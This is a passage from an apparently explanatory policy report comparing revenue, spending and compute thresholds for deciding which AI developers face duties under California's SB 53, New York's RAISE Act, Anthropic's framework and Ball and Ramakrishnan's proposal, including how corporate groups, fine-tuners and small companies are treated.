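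The new entrant has trained a model using twice California's compute threshold, but it has only the lighter duties there because it has sold nothing. The spending tests cover it. Anthropic's rule also covers it, but only because the rule includes R&D spending as an alternative to revenue.

Whether a revenue threshold covers the open-weight group depends largely on how the law treats its owners. California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but an affiliate must control the developer, be under its control or share a controlling owner with it. A company with a sixth of the shares would probably not qualify. In New York, the amendment bill from the New York State Senate (2026) defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could argue that the six companies together are the developer, whose revenue would then be far above $500 million.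 The proposals by Ball and Ramakrishnan and by Anthropic would not cover the group because its budget is too small, although nobody could recall its model after release.

California counts the original training run when deciding whether the fine-tuner's model is a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute the company itself used, which for the fine-tuner is only 1% of the threshold. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify whether the original run counts toward the fine-tuner's total. If it does, the fine-tuner qualifies, because it earns more than $500 million from AI. The firm that trained the original model may have its own duties, but it can't assess changes another company makes later.

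### What revenue and spending fail to measure

Developers usually build capable models before those models bring in revenue. If the new entrant earned nothing in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, California would treat it as large only from January 2028. A company that kept its best model for its own research might never reach the revenue threshold, and so might never have to report on internal use, which only large developers must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover such a company earlier because it includes planned spending, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's budget.

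The kind of revenue matters too. California uses gross revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would have the full duties even if it earned nothing from AI. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, which is closer to the concern but harder to measure, because someone has to decide, for example, how much of the price of an office-software subscription is for its AI assistant. Gross revenue is simpler and easier for outsiders to verify, and SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions with both qualities when it reviews the law each year.

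Research spending depends even more on accounting. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 H100s for a year to run identical experiments. One rents its chips at $2 an hour each, roughly the price in the Grok 4 estimate, and pays about $1.75 billion. The other bought its chips at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price, and spreads the $3.1 billion over five years, so it records about $620 million a year plus electricity. On compute alone, only the company that rents would clearly exceed a $1 billion threshold. If the law counted purchases when companies paid for them, the company that bought its chips would exceed the threshold in the first year and could fall below it in the next four.

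A law could avoid this by valuing all compute at a standard rental price, regardless of who owns the chips. The company would still have to separate research from work for customers, which is also the hardest part of auditing a cap on research compute.

### Counting a corporate group as one company

Size tests need a rule for companies under common control. Suppose a parent company has one subsidiary that trains models and earns nothing, another that sells them for $450 million a year, and a third that earns $300 million a year from renting out computers. None exceeds $500 million alone, but together they earn $750 million. California and New York would count their combined revenue because they have the same controlling owner.

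Ball and Ramakrishnan point to other areas of law for ways to deal with companies that split up their spending to avoid a threshold. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Under labour law, nominally separate businesses can count as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these methods would work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

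This answer is convincing for a large laboratory that splits itself up, but less so for genuine partnerships. The six owners of the open-weight group are independent companies and may have had good reasons to share the cost. Similarly, a cloud company could supply most of a developer's chips and own a quarter of its shares without legally controlling it.

SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't specify whether to add up their compute if two companies in one group each train part of a model. New York's broader definition of a person could help resolve this. Anthropic's criteria for covered developers don't mention affiliates, so a bill based on them would need a rule for combining affiliates' figures.

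New York also requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. That could help the state work out which companies act together. But only large developers have to file this, so the open-weight group would not have to disclose its owners unless the state had already classified it as large.

### A small company with a dangerous model

A more basic objection is that a small company could build something dangerous without reaching any of these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for risks from AI behind the frontier. They think a separate law could cover smaller firms if only a manageable number had the dangerous capability, but they doubt this would last. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan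 are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, and argue that frontier companies would still need their own rules.

That argument justifies some oversight of large companies but leaves a gap that could grow quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that costs $100 million in compute today will cost about $3.7 million in three years, even if hardware gets no cheaper. A company could then train such a model without approaching any of the spending tests above. California's legislature recognised in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may need to pass another law.

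Anthropic suggests that adding a capability threshold may make sense as training costs fall. Such a threshold could cover a small company, but someone would have to test the company's models first, as with the European power to designate individual models. A threshold based on developer size is better suited to dangers that appear first at the largest developers.

### Do size tests favour established companies?

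Supporters argue that size tests help competition because they exempt start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high enough threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration and let regulators focus on the companies that matter most. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. The magazine countered that a handful arguably could, since building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital.

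The companies most likely to suffer are those that have just crossed the threshold. If the full duties cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of a company's revenue at $500 million and 0.1% at $20 billion. New York will also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running its AI office. The act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, and equal shares would take the largest percentage of revenue from the smallest companies in the group.

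For now the effect on competition is probably small in either direction, because the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. New York's amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic's framework would have a larger effect, since a new entrant might have to pay for outside evaluations and wait for permission to release a model before earning any revenue. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by adding duties in steps as a company grows, though this would let a developer with a capable model and little revenue avoid some scrutiny for longer.
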